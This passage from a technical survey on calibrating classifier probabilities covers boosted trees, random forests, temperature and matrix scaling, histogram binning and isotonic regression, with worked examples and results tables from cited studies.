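These log-losses probably use base-2 logarithms. Even the recalibrated models score about 0.8 on the particle physics problem, while always answering 50% would score 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1.0 with base 2. The models would therefore be worse than that constant guess if the logarithms were natural. If they are base 2, multiplying the figures by 0.69 makes them comparable with log-losses elsewhere.

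Every method greatly improves on the raw votes with stumps, but logistic correction makes the loss worse than no correction when the trees are full. The formula assumes that $F$ is close to half the true log-odds, but full trees can separate the training data and drive $F$ far beyond that, so the corrected probabilities are near 0 or 1. Boosting on log-loss fails for the same reason, even though Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana limited the number of rounds. On the more balanced of the two letter problems, boosting on log-loss had a cross entropy of 0.346, compared with 0.145 for AdaBoost with Platt scaling.

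Platt scaling and isotonic regression avoid this problem because they use held-out labels to learn what probability each vote share corresponds to. For boosted trees, they cut cross entropy by about 21% and squared error by about 13%. Recalibrated boosted trees had the lowest average loss of the ten learning methods in the study, including neural networks and random forests. Recalibration hardly changed bagged trees, which average trees grown on resampled data. It made neural networks slightly worse and random forests slightly better.

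Whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression worked better depended on the amount of calibration data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 examples, doubling it each time, with ten trials per problem. Recalibration improved boosted trees even with very small sets. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression below about 2,000 examples, because isotonic regression is more flexible and so overfits more easily.

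A single correction curve also assumes that every input needs the same adjustment. In *Probability Calibration Trees*, Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018) instead grew a decision tree on the original features and fitted a separate version of Platt scaling in each leaf. They tested this on 32 tabular datasets with four types of model that tend to give poor probabilities, including boosted trees and boosted stumps. Their method had lower squared error on average than Platt scaling or isotonic regression applied to all inputs at once. This suggests that the distortion varies across the input space.

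### Current boosting libraries

Recent studies disagree about whether boosting on log-loss still has a calibration problem. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared random forests with histogram gradient boosting, a fast version of boosting that bins feature values before splitting. Average ECE was 0.023 for the forests and 0.082 for boosting, and the paper describes boosting as sharp and overconfident. In a check on the number of trees, boosting's ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.125. The paper concludes that poor calibration is inherent to the algorithm and not a sign of underfitting. A rise with more trees would also fit the case of the ten training examples, where confidence keeps growing as long as training continues.

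The paper mainly studies a different cause of miscalibration, the synthetic examples that practitioners often add to the training data when one class is rare. The model then learns from data in which that class is more common than it really is. Adding synthetic examples raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.033 for the forests and from 0.082 to 0.089 for boosting. Recalibration corrected the probabilities but slightly lowered the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. This is probably because lowering the inflated probabilities leaves fewer examples above the usual cut-off of 0.5.

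Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found much less need for recalibration. They evaluated 21 types of classifier on tabular two-class problems. Before recalibration, CatBoost had the second-best average rank on both log-loss and Brier score, and recalibrating it generally worsened its log-loss. Across all models, Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression slightly increased log-loss on average. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest average gain from any method was about 0.008%.

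Recalibration may have hurt CatBoost partly because it left less data for training, since some went into the calibration set. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that their design cannot separate this effect from that of the correction itself. Their results still show that a current boosting library can give good probabilities without recalibration, which the 2005 experiments gave little reason to expect.

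### Random forests pull in two directions

A forest that averages its trees' probabilities reports

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability from tree $j$. Suppose a forest of 100 trees receives an input that is almost certain to belong to class 1. Ninety trees give it a probability of 1. The other ten, whose random samples or features missed an important clue, give it 0.4. The average is 0.94. No tree can go above 1 to compensate, so any disagreement pulls the average down. If 99% of such inputs really belong to class 1, the forest is underconfident by 5 points. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, cite a 2008 study by Boström that observed this pull towards equal probabilities.

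Fully grown trees have the opposite effect. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class, so a single tree gives probabilities of only 0 or 1. Averaging the trees gives values in between only if the trees disagree.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides the class, so the only feature is useless. A fully grown tree then gives each new input the label of the nearest training example in that tree's resample. Each training example appears in about 63% of the resamples, so the nearest one decides the answer of about 63% of the trees, and the second nearest decides another 23%. A large forest's confidence is therefore at least 0.63 on every input, although its accuracy is only 50%. When the two nearest examples share a label, which happens half the time, its confidence is at least 0.86 and its accuracy is still 50%.

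With more features in the data, the trees can split on different ones and so rely on different training examples, which brings their average prediction closer to 0.5. Shaker and Hüllermeier found this pattern in simulations with 1,000 points from two overlapping groups. When the overlap was large, forests with default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme, particularly with few features, and every recalibration method tested improved them. Similarly, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) argues that letting each split choose from more features makes the trees more alike and moves the forest's predictions closer to 0 or 1.

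Because of the same resampling, a forest does very well on its own training data. About 63% of the trees were trained on any given training example and, if fully grown, return its label. A fairer test uses out-of-bag predictions, which average only the trees not trained on that example. In *Storms prediction* (2008), a forest ranked its training examples almost perfectly using all its trees, but much less well out-of-bag.

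### Tree depth and what recalibration cannot repair

The expected Brier score has three parts. Calibration loss measures how far the reported probabilities are from the observed frequencies among inputs that receive the same output. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities differ among those inputs. The third part is noise that no model could remove. Grouping loss and noise make up the refinement error, which recalibration does not change.

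Shaker and Hüllermeier illustrate this with a single tree and a handful of possible inputs. The noise is 0.35 in every row.

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

More splits usually reduce grouping loss because each leaf covers more similar inputs, but they also leave fewer examples for estimating each leaf's probability. The last tree outputs only 0 or 1, so it assigns the same probability to very different inputs. Its calibration loss is 0.29 and its grouping loss is 0.12, nearly five times that of the tree with one split. Perfect recalibration would remove only the calibration loss, while choosing a better depth lowers both.

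Depth had a similar effect on whole forests. Shaker and Hüllermeier grew forests with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8 on simulated data with known probabilities, and the forests with a maximum depth of 4 came closest to those probabilities. The errors also shrank as the forest grew from 5 trees to 50 and then to 500.

### Does a tuned forest need recalibration?

Researchers have long disagreed about how well calibrated random forests are. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) cites two earlier studies that found their probabilities good and two that found room for improvement. To settle the question, Shaker and Hüllermeier compared recalibrated forests with forests they had only tuned or enlarged. They used 30 tabular two-class datasets of 130 to 14,980 examples each. The default forest had 100 fully grown trees, the tuned one had 100 trees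 with depth and other settings chosen by cross-validation, and the large one had 500 trees. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Forest | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.2% | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Tuned | 87.4% | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Large | 88.4% | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Platt scaling | 87.0% | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 86.8% | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
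| Venn–Abers | 86.7% | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |

The Brier scores cover only one of the two classes, so they are half what the usual multiclass formula would give. Venn–Abers runs isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and combines the two results.

Whether recalibration helped depended on the measure. Compared with the tuned forest, Venn–Abers had a lower ECE but a worse Brier score, while Platt scaling had a lower log-loss but a higher ECE. Isotonic regression more than tripled the log-loss and did worst on small datasets. On one with 145 examples, its log-loss was 3.95, against 0.50 for the tuned forest. The tuned forest was in the statistically best group on all four measures, and Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that it often matches or beats the best recalibration methods.

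The recalibrated forests probably lost some accuracy because they were trained on 80% of the data, while the others were trained on 90%. The ECE figures are also very noisy for small datasets, because a test set of 13 examples cannot fill 20 bins.

On one dataset of brain recordings, the tuned forest had an accuracy of only 72.4%, compared with 93.4% for the default forest. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both had an accuracy of 73%, which suggests they were also applied to the tuned forest. They improved its Brier score from 0.200 to about 0.178, but the default forest scored 0.068. Without this dataset, the tuned forest's average Brier score would be 0.084, slightly better than the default's 0.086.

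In a separate simulation, the tuned forest came closer to the true probabilities than any recalibration method, even when the calibration set was as large as the training set. That comparison favours tuning, because distance from the true probabilities includes grouping loss, which recalibration cannot reduce.

Sinaga and Nair (2025) are more positive about recalibration in general. In *Calibration Meets Reality*, they report that Platt scaling and isotonic regression consistently improved calibration measures on two-class problems across a range of datasets and model types. These improvements need not conflict with the results above, where Venn–Abers had a lower ECE than the tuned forest but a worse Brier score.

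Calibration also depends on the metric used for tuning. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) tuned forests for AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A higher AUC came with worse calibration on test data for forests of classification trees, but with better calibration for forests of regression trees, which predict the 0-or-1 label as a number. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so tuning for it does not directly reward accurate probabilities.

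To recalibrate a forest without giving up training data, one can fit the correction to out-of-bag predictions. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared this with using a separate calibration set on the same 30 datasets. With out-of-bag predictions, isotonic regression had better accuracy, Brier score, log-loss and ECE. Platt scaling improved on the first three, but its ECE got worse.

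## How do temperature scaling and its extensions change the scores?

Most of these corrections descend from Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines. Those are two-class models that output an unbounded score instead of a probability. Given a score $s$, Platt scaling reports a probability of

$$\sigma(as + b)$$

for the positive class, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The number $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ shifts them. The user chooses the pair that gives the lowest log-loss on the calibration set. For a two-class network, $s$ is simply the logit. Guo and colleagues extended the idea to many classes in three ways, called temperature, vector and matrix scaling.

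### One temperature for every image

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, toward $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, and temperatures below 1 push them apart, toward 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest.

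Suppose a network gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The effect on log-loss depends on which class is correct.

| True class | Log-loss at temperature 1 | Log-loss at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.143 | 0.408 |
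| Second | 2.143 | 1.408 |
| Third | 4.143 | 2.408 |

The higher temperature raises the loss by 0.265 when the first class is true and lowers it by 0.735 when the second is. If the answer is always one of those two, the higher temperature lowers the average loss only when the first class is true less than 73.5% of the time.

The fitting rule is again to minimise log-loss on the calibration set. The loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so it has no false minima, and the solver in the CalArena benchmark of Berta and colleagues finds the best value by repeatedly halving an interval. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves:

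$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the classes occurred with the network's probabilities.

The simple network from earlier gives every new image logits of 4, 2 and 0. Its first choice is right for 80% of images, and its second choice is right for the other 20%. The average true logit is 3.6, but at temperature 1 the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities is 3.70. A temperature of 1.16 makes the two averages equal and lowers the log-loss from 0.543 to 0.536. The confidence is then 0.826, still slightly above the accuracy of 0.80. This is because the third class never occurs, so giving it a low probability also reduces the log-loss, and temperature scaling can only do that by keeping the temperature down.

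Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead propose choosing the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. In the example, this gives a temperature of 1.27 and an ECE of zero, but a log-loss of 0.538. So even when only the temperature is tuned, the value that gives the lowest calibration error can differ slightly from the one that gives the lowest log-loss.

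The two rules give similar results on real networks. Clarté and colleagues applied both to eight networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The log-loss rule gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, and the confidence rule gave 1.16 to 2.28. All are above 1, as expected for overconfident networks. The ECEs from the two rules never differed by more than half a percentage point.

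### Why the predicted class cannot change

Let $a$ be the class with the largest logit, and let $b$ be any other class, so that $z_a > z_b$. Since $T$ is positive, $z_a/T > z_b/T$. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{z_a/T} > e^{z_b/T}$. The softmax divides both numbers by the same positive sum, so $p_a(T) > p_b(T)$. Class $a$ therefore still has the largest probability, and accuracy cannot change. The same argument applies to every pair of classes, so the whole ranking within an image stays the same.

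Temperature scaling is also reversible, because anyone who knows $T$ can recover the original probabilities. Berta and colleagues point out in CalArena that a one-to-one correction leaves refinement error unchanged. The fitted temperature cannot raise log-loss on the calibration set, because the options included a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If log-loss rises on the test set, the temperature was wrong for those images, perhaps because the calibration set was small or unrepresentative.

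Temperature scaling can still change how images rank by confidence. If a network gives one image probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, it is more confident about the first. At temperature 2 the confidences become 0.47 and 0.52, so the order reverses. This matters in a system that sends its least confident predictions to a person. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) scored how well confidence identifies the images worth rejecting. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered this score slightly, from 93.96 to 93.62, although accuracy stayed the same.

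### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every class, so it can leave errors in individual classes. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) report that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 had nearly calibrated confidence after temperature scaling, but its probabilities for two of the classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions, which no single temperature can correct.

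Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier $a_k$ and offset $b_k$, and so replaces $z_k$ with $a_k z_k + b_k$. Matrix scaling replaces the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full $K \times K$ matrix, so each new score can depend on all the old ones. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, has the same form but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities:

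$$\text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

They derived it by assuming that the probability vectors of each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over such vectors. The method can be useful even if that assumption doesn't hold.

| Method | Fitted numbers | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
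| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

The larger methods can change the predicted class because they treat classes differently. The earlier example model always forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Temperature scaling must keep the last two probabilities equal. Vector scaling can leave the multipliers at 1 and use offsets of 0, 0.51 and −1.10, which turn the forecast into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The predicted class then moves from the first, which is correct 40% of the time, to the second, which is correct 50% of the time.

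Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration can also correct confusion between particular pairs of classes. On SVHN, one weight that Kull and colleagues fitted raised the probability of class 2 whenever the network gave class 8 a high probability. After the correction, the network mistook class 2 for class 8 26 fewer times.

The calibration set may be too small to fit so many parameters reliably. With 5,000 calibration images and 100 classes, there are about 50 images per class, but matrix scaling fits 101 parameters for each class's score. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, whereas temperature and vector scaling both lowered it to about 1.3%. On ImageNet, matrix scaling did not converge. The multipliers in vector scaling came out nearly equal, so its effect was much the same as that of a single temperature. They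 concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularization.

Guo and colleagues thought that networks' errors were close to one-dimensional, but Kull and colleagues found that this was true of only some networks. They used matrix scaling with penalties on the squared offsets and the squared off-diagonal entries of $W$, which link different classes, and left the diagonal free. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation within the calibration set. Across 14 combinations of network and dataset, this method had the best average rank on log-loss. To check whether the links between classes mattered, they set the off-diagonal entries of the fitted matrices to zero. This made almost no difference in six cases but clearly worsened the log-loss in the other eight.

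Matrix scaling uses slightly more information than Dirichlet calibration because its inputs are logits rather than probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 10, so Dirichlet calibration produces the same output for both. With penalties on both methods, matrix scaling had a lower log-loss in 11 of the 14 cases, but the average difference was under 1%.

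### Structured matrix scaling

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, begin by asking what shape the correction ought to have. Suppose a two-class model's logits follow a normal distribution within each class. If both classes are equally common, with means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the true log-odds at logit $s$ are

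$$-0.375s^2 + 2.5s - 0.807.$$

An input with a logit of 4 belongs to the positive class 96% of the time, but one with a logit of 6 only 67% of the time, because the negative class is more spread out and so produces more of the extreme scores. Platt scaling cannot reproduce this curve, since it only stretches and shifts the logit. It can fit the curve when the two classes have equal standard deviations, because the squared term then disappears. Temperature scaling also needs the constant term to be zero.

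With many classes, the same reasoning leads to a correction with $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or about a million for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues considered that too many and used matrix scaling instead, which is the right form when the logits have the same covariance in every class.

Their method first applies temperature scaling, so that confident and unconfident models start on a similar scale. If $\ell$ is the vector of log-probabilities after that step, the corrected output is

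$$\text{softmax}\bigl((I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,\ell + b\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ adjusts each class's multiplier, $M$ links different classes and has zeros on its diagonal, and $b$ holds the offsets. The fit minimises log-loss on the $n$ calibration examples plus a penalty:

$$\frac{K}{n}\|b\|^2 + \frac{K}{n}\|v\|^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2$$

When $v$, $M$ and $b$ are all zero, the method is ordinary temperature scaling. The penalty pulls all three towards zero, more strongly when there are many classes or few examples. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the penalty factor is 0.02 for $v$ and $b$ and 1.98 for $M$, so linking two classes takes much stronger evidence than changing $v$ or $b$. With ten times as many examples, all three factors would be a tenth as large.

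Kull and colleagues had instead divided each penalty by the number of parameters in its group, which weakens the penalty on each link as classes are added. Berta and colleagues searched over both designs on 33 tabular datasets and found that penalties that grew with group size generally worked better. On 32 other datasets, the best settings from that search did no better than setting every adjustable constant to 1, so they kept the constants at 1.

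On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling without a penalty raised log-loss by 8 to 38 for the five networks tested. An increase that large means it gave the true class of many images a probability of practically zero. Structured matrix scaling lowered log-loss for all five. It beat temperature scaling by 0.14 for the old LeNet but by only 0.006 to 0.027 for the other four, so temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement on those four.

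The results for Dirichlet calibration depend heavily on how the user sets its penalties. Kull and colleagues used it to lower the log-loss of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 1.69 to 1.10. When Berta and colleagues applied it to the same network's outputs, it raised log-loss by 0.40. They used a fixed default penalty in their tabular tests to save time, and probably did so here too.

### More flexible corrections that keep the predicted class

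Ensemble temperature scaling, which Zhang, Kailkhura and Han proposed in 2020, averages three sets of probabilities:

$$w_1\, p_k(T) + w_2\, p_k + w_3\, \frac{1}{K}$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the user fits them together with the temperature, so there are three free numbers regardless of the number of classes. The first two parts rank the classes identically and the third gives them all the same probability, so the predicted class stays the same (unless $w_3$ is 1, which makes every class tie). The third part also limits the log-loss from a confident mistake. With 100 classes and $w_3 = 0.05$, every class gets a probability of at least 0.0005, so no image can have a log-loss above 7.6.

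In the same year, Rahimi and colleagues proposed a broad family of corrections that keep the order of the classes within each image. A simple way is to apply one increasing function to every logit. For example, a function that halves only the part of a logit above 2 turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 3, 2 and 0. Temperature scaling is the special case in which the function is a straight line through zero. Qian, Liang and Adams published another extension of temperature scaling in 2025, based on what they call homogenizing maps. Berta and colleagues left both methods out of CalArena because the methods were too slow to run on every experiment.

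In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) let the temperature vary from image to image. A small neural network takes the image's ten largest logits, sorted from high to low, and returns a temperature for that image. It has two hidden layers of five units each, for a total of 91 parameters. Sorting preserves the pattern of the logits but removes the information about which classes they belong to. Dividing an image's logits by any positive number keeps their order, so accuracy again does not change.

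They compared this with several other methods, using ECE on the test images.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | Per-image temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 12.96% | 3.64% | 2.11% | 0.82% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6.26% | 1.85% | 1.35% | 1.34% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.98% | 5.91% | 2.94% | 1.43% |

One order-preserving method from Rahimi and colleagues was less consistent in this comparison, with an ECE of 1.53% for the ResNet-50 but 9.30% for VGG19. However, Tomani and colleagues ran it without tuning its settings.

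Temperature scaling doubled MobileNetV2's ECE, which shows that fitting the temperature by log-loss does not guarantee a lower calibration error. Tomani and colleagues fitted their per-image temperatures by squared error but the single temperature by log-loss, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from the loss function.

Per-image temperatures keep accuracy but can lose information, because the correction is no longer one-to-one. For example, an image with logits of 4, 2 and 0 and a temperature of 2 gets the same probabilities as an image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1. If the network was right more often on images like the first, the output no longer shows that difference, and refinement error can rise.

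Joy and colleagues base each image's temperature on the network's internal features, which its last layer uses to compute the logits. One small model measures how typical an image's features are of each class, and a second turns those measurements into a temperature. They object to using a single temperature because a value above 1 lowers confidence on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, their method generally gave higher temperatures to animals than to vehicles, which are easier to classify.

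For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE to 2.95%, compared with 3.76% for a single temperature. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 4.5% and 7.6%, although both varied by more than 1.5 points between training runs. The CIFAR-100 rejection score that had dropped to 93.62 rose to 94.03, close to its uncorrected value. Because the features contain information that the probabilities don't, this kind of correction can in principle reduce refinement error, which no function of the probabilities alone can do.

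### Forests have probabilities but no logits

Temperature scaling can use the class scores of boosted trees as logits, but a random forest outputs only probabilities. One could treat these as logits and compute $\text{softmax}(p/T)$, or take logarithms first and compute $\text{softmax}(\ln p/T)$.

For a network, the second option is exactly ordinary temperature scaling. The log-probabilities equal the logits minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the softmax cancels that constant. The formula simplifies to

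$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so temperature scaling never needed logits in the first place, as Kull and colleagues point out.

The first option gives very different results. Suppose a ten-class forest assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes and zero to the other seven.

| Input to the softmax | Temperature | First | Second | Third | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
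| Probabilities | 1 | 0.162 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| Probabilities | 0.2 | 0.605 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Log-probabilities | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0 |

With raw probabilities as inputs, a temperature of 1 reduces the confidence from 0.6 to 0.16. Even a forest whose trees all agreed would get only 0.23. A temperature of 0.2 brings the confidence back to about 0.6, but it halves the second class's probability and gives a total of 21% to seven classes that had none. The softmax turns differences between its inputs into ratios between its outputs, so probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same ratio as 0.51 and 0.50. No temperature leaves every forecast unchanged, so this version can make a perfectly calibrated forest worse. Both versions keep the predicted class, so the problem would not show up in the accuracy.

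Platt scaling involves the same choice. CalArena, by Berta and colleagues, reports that scikit-learn applies it directly to probabilities. Suppose a two-class model is already calibrated, and choose $a$ and $b$ so that 0.5 and 0.9 stay the same. Scaling the probabilities this way then changes 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.99 to 0.94. With the logit as input, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ would leave every probability unchanged.

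AdaBoost's vote share is an exception. The earlier formula for converting a vote share $f$ into a probability equals $\sigma(4Af - 2A)$, where $A$ is the sum of the voting weights. This is Platt scaling applied directly to the vote share, so taking the logit first would be a mistake. The right input depends on whether a model's output already behaves like a probability or is closer to a rescaled log-odds.

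Taking logarithms also causes a problem, because forests often give a class a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kull and colleagues replace zeros with $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, which is about the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic handles normally and has a logarithm of −708. Berta and colleagues use a minimum logarithm of about −90, the equivalent limit for single precision.

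The value substituted for the logarithm of zero can determine the fitted temperature. For example, 1,000 calibration examples might all receive the forecast in the table, which is accurate except that one example belongs to a class with probability zero. If the substitute is −708, that example alone adds 0.7 to the average log-loss, and the best temperature is about 80. The confidence then drops from 0.6 to 0.34, barely above an even split among three classes. With the single-precision limit, the best temperature is about 1.3 and the confidence is 0.54.

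Such cases may help explain why temperature scaling ranked no better on log-loss than leaving the scores uncorrected when Kull and colleagues tested random forests on 21 tabular datasets. Mixing in a small uniform probability before taking logarithms is safer, because then no class starts at zero.

The opposite problem occurs when the model classifies every calibration example correctly. Log-loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so there is no best temperature. Berta and colleagues prevent this in structured matrix scaling by applying Laplace smoothing during the temperature step. The smoothing in effect adds a small amount to every class.

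## How do binning, isotonic regression and other flexible methods work?

Temperature scaling and its extensions fit the parameters of a fixed formula. In the methods in this section, the shape of the correction depends more on the calibration data. Most of them were built for two classes, where they take the probability $p$ that a model gives to the positive class and return a corrected one.

### Histogram binning

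Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, turns a reliability diagram into a correction. The user divides the predicted probabilities from 0 to 1 into bins and computes the fraction of calibration examples in each bin that are positive. That fraction then replaces every new prediction that falls into the bin. If a bin is empty, the version by Berta and colleagues uses the fraction of positives in the whole calibration set.

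Bins of equal width work badly when most predictions are close together. If 90% of a network's confidences are above 0.9, ten equal-width bins give all of those inputs the same probability. Quantile bins avoid this by holding equal numbers of examples. With either method, more bins give more detail but noisier estimates, because each bin holds fewer examples. When the true frequency is 80%, the frequency measured in a bin of 100 examples is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and in a bin of 10 by about 13.

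Binning can also reverse the order of two predictions. Suppose the calibration set has eight examples with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and labels of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Four equal-width bins hold two examples each and give probabilities of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. A score of 0.70 then becomes 1, while a score of 0.90 becomes 0.5.

Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed scaling-binning in 2019. It fits Platt scaling first and then bins the output, so it needs fewer bins.

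### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. It looks for the function $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - m(p_i)\bigr)^2$$

among all functions that never decrease as $p$ rises. Here $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Without the restriction, the best fit would simply repeat the labels. With it, neighbouring examples whose labels are in the wrong order have to share a value, and the value with the smallest squared error is their average.

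The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function in one pass. It reads the labels from the lowest score to the highest and puts each in a new block. Whenever a block's average is lower than that of the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and compares the merged block with the one before that. On the eight examples it works as follows.

| Next label | What happens | Block averages so far |
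|---|---|---|
| 0 | new block | 0 |
| 1 | new block | 0, 1 |
| 0 | merges with the 1 | 0, 1/2 |
| 0 | merges with the 1/2 | 0, 1/3 |
| 1 | new block | 0, 1/3, 1 |
| 1 | new block | 0, 1/3, 1, 1 |
| 0 | merges with the last 1, then with the other | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 1 | new block | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

The result is a step function with four flat steps. The squared error falls from 1.80 for the original scores to 1.33, the lowest that any non-decreasing function can reach. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, prove that this function also minimises log-loss and every other proper score, as Brümmer and du Preez had shown in 2013. The user therefore doesn't have to choose which loss to minimise, unlike when fitting a temperature.

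Each step equals the average label of its examples, so isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for new data by limiting the number of steps. With yes-or-no labels, $n$ examples can produce at most roughly $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ steps. For eight examples the exact limit is 4, which the staircase above reaches, and for 1,000 examples it is 89. Since there are few steps, most examples lie on steps that average many labels, and those averages become more stable as the calibration set grows.

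Calibration error on new data therefore shrinks towards zero at least about as fast as $n^{-1/6}$, whatever the model or the data. This is slow, since halving the bound takes about 64 times as many examples. If the true frequencies don't fluctuate too wildly with the score, earlier work gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, and eight times as many examples are enough to halve the bound. Platt scaling cannot have this kind of guarantee because it gives almost every input its own probability, so there are never enough examples at any one value to check its calibration.

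Scores outside the range of the calibration set need a separate rule. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses a scikit-learn option that gives them the value at the nearest end of the staircase. In the example, any score above 0.90 would get a probability of 1 based on a single label, and one mistake there would make the log-loss infinite.

### Removing the flat steps

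The staircase gives scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 the same probability, so their order is lost. Centered isotonic regression, introduced by Oron and Flournoy in 2017, keeps the blocks but assigns each block's average label only to the mean score of its examples. It then draws straight lines between these points. In the example, the points are (0.10, 0), (0.30, 1/3), (0.70, 2/3) and (0.90, 1).

| Score | Label | Four equal bins | Isotonic | Centered isotonic |
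|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Centered isotonic regression gives different scores different probabilities, except possibly at the two ends of the range, but it fits the calibration examples less closely. Its squared error here is 1.96, even worse than with no correction, though eight examples are far too few to judge a method. On real data, in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, it ranked well above ordinary isotonic regression, although the average difference in Brier score across 832 of its experiments on two-class tabular data was only 0.0007.

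### Other corrections for two classes

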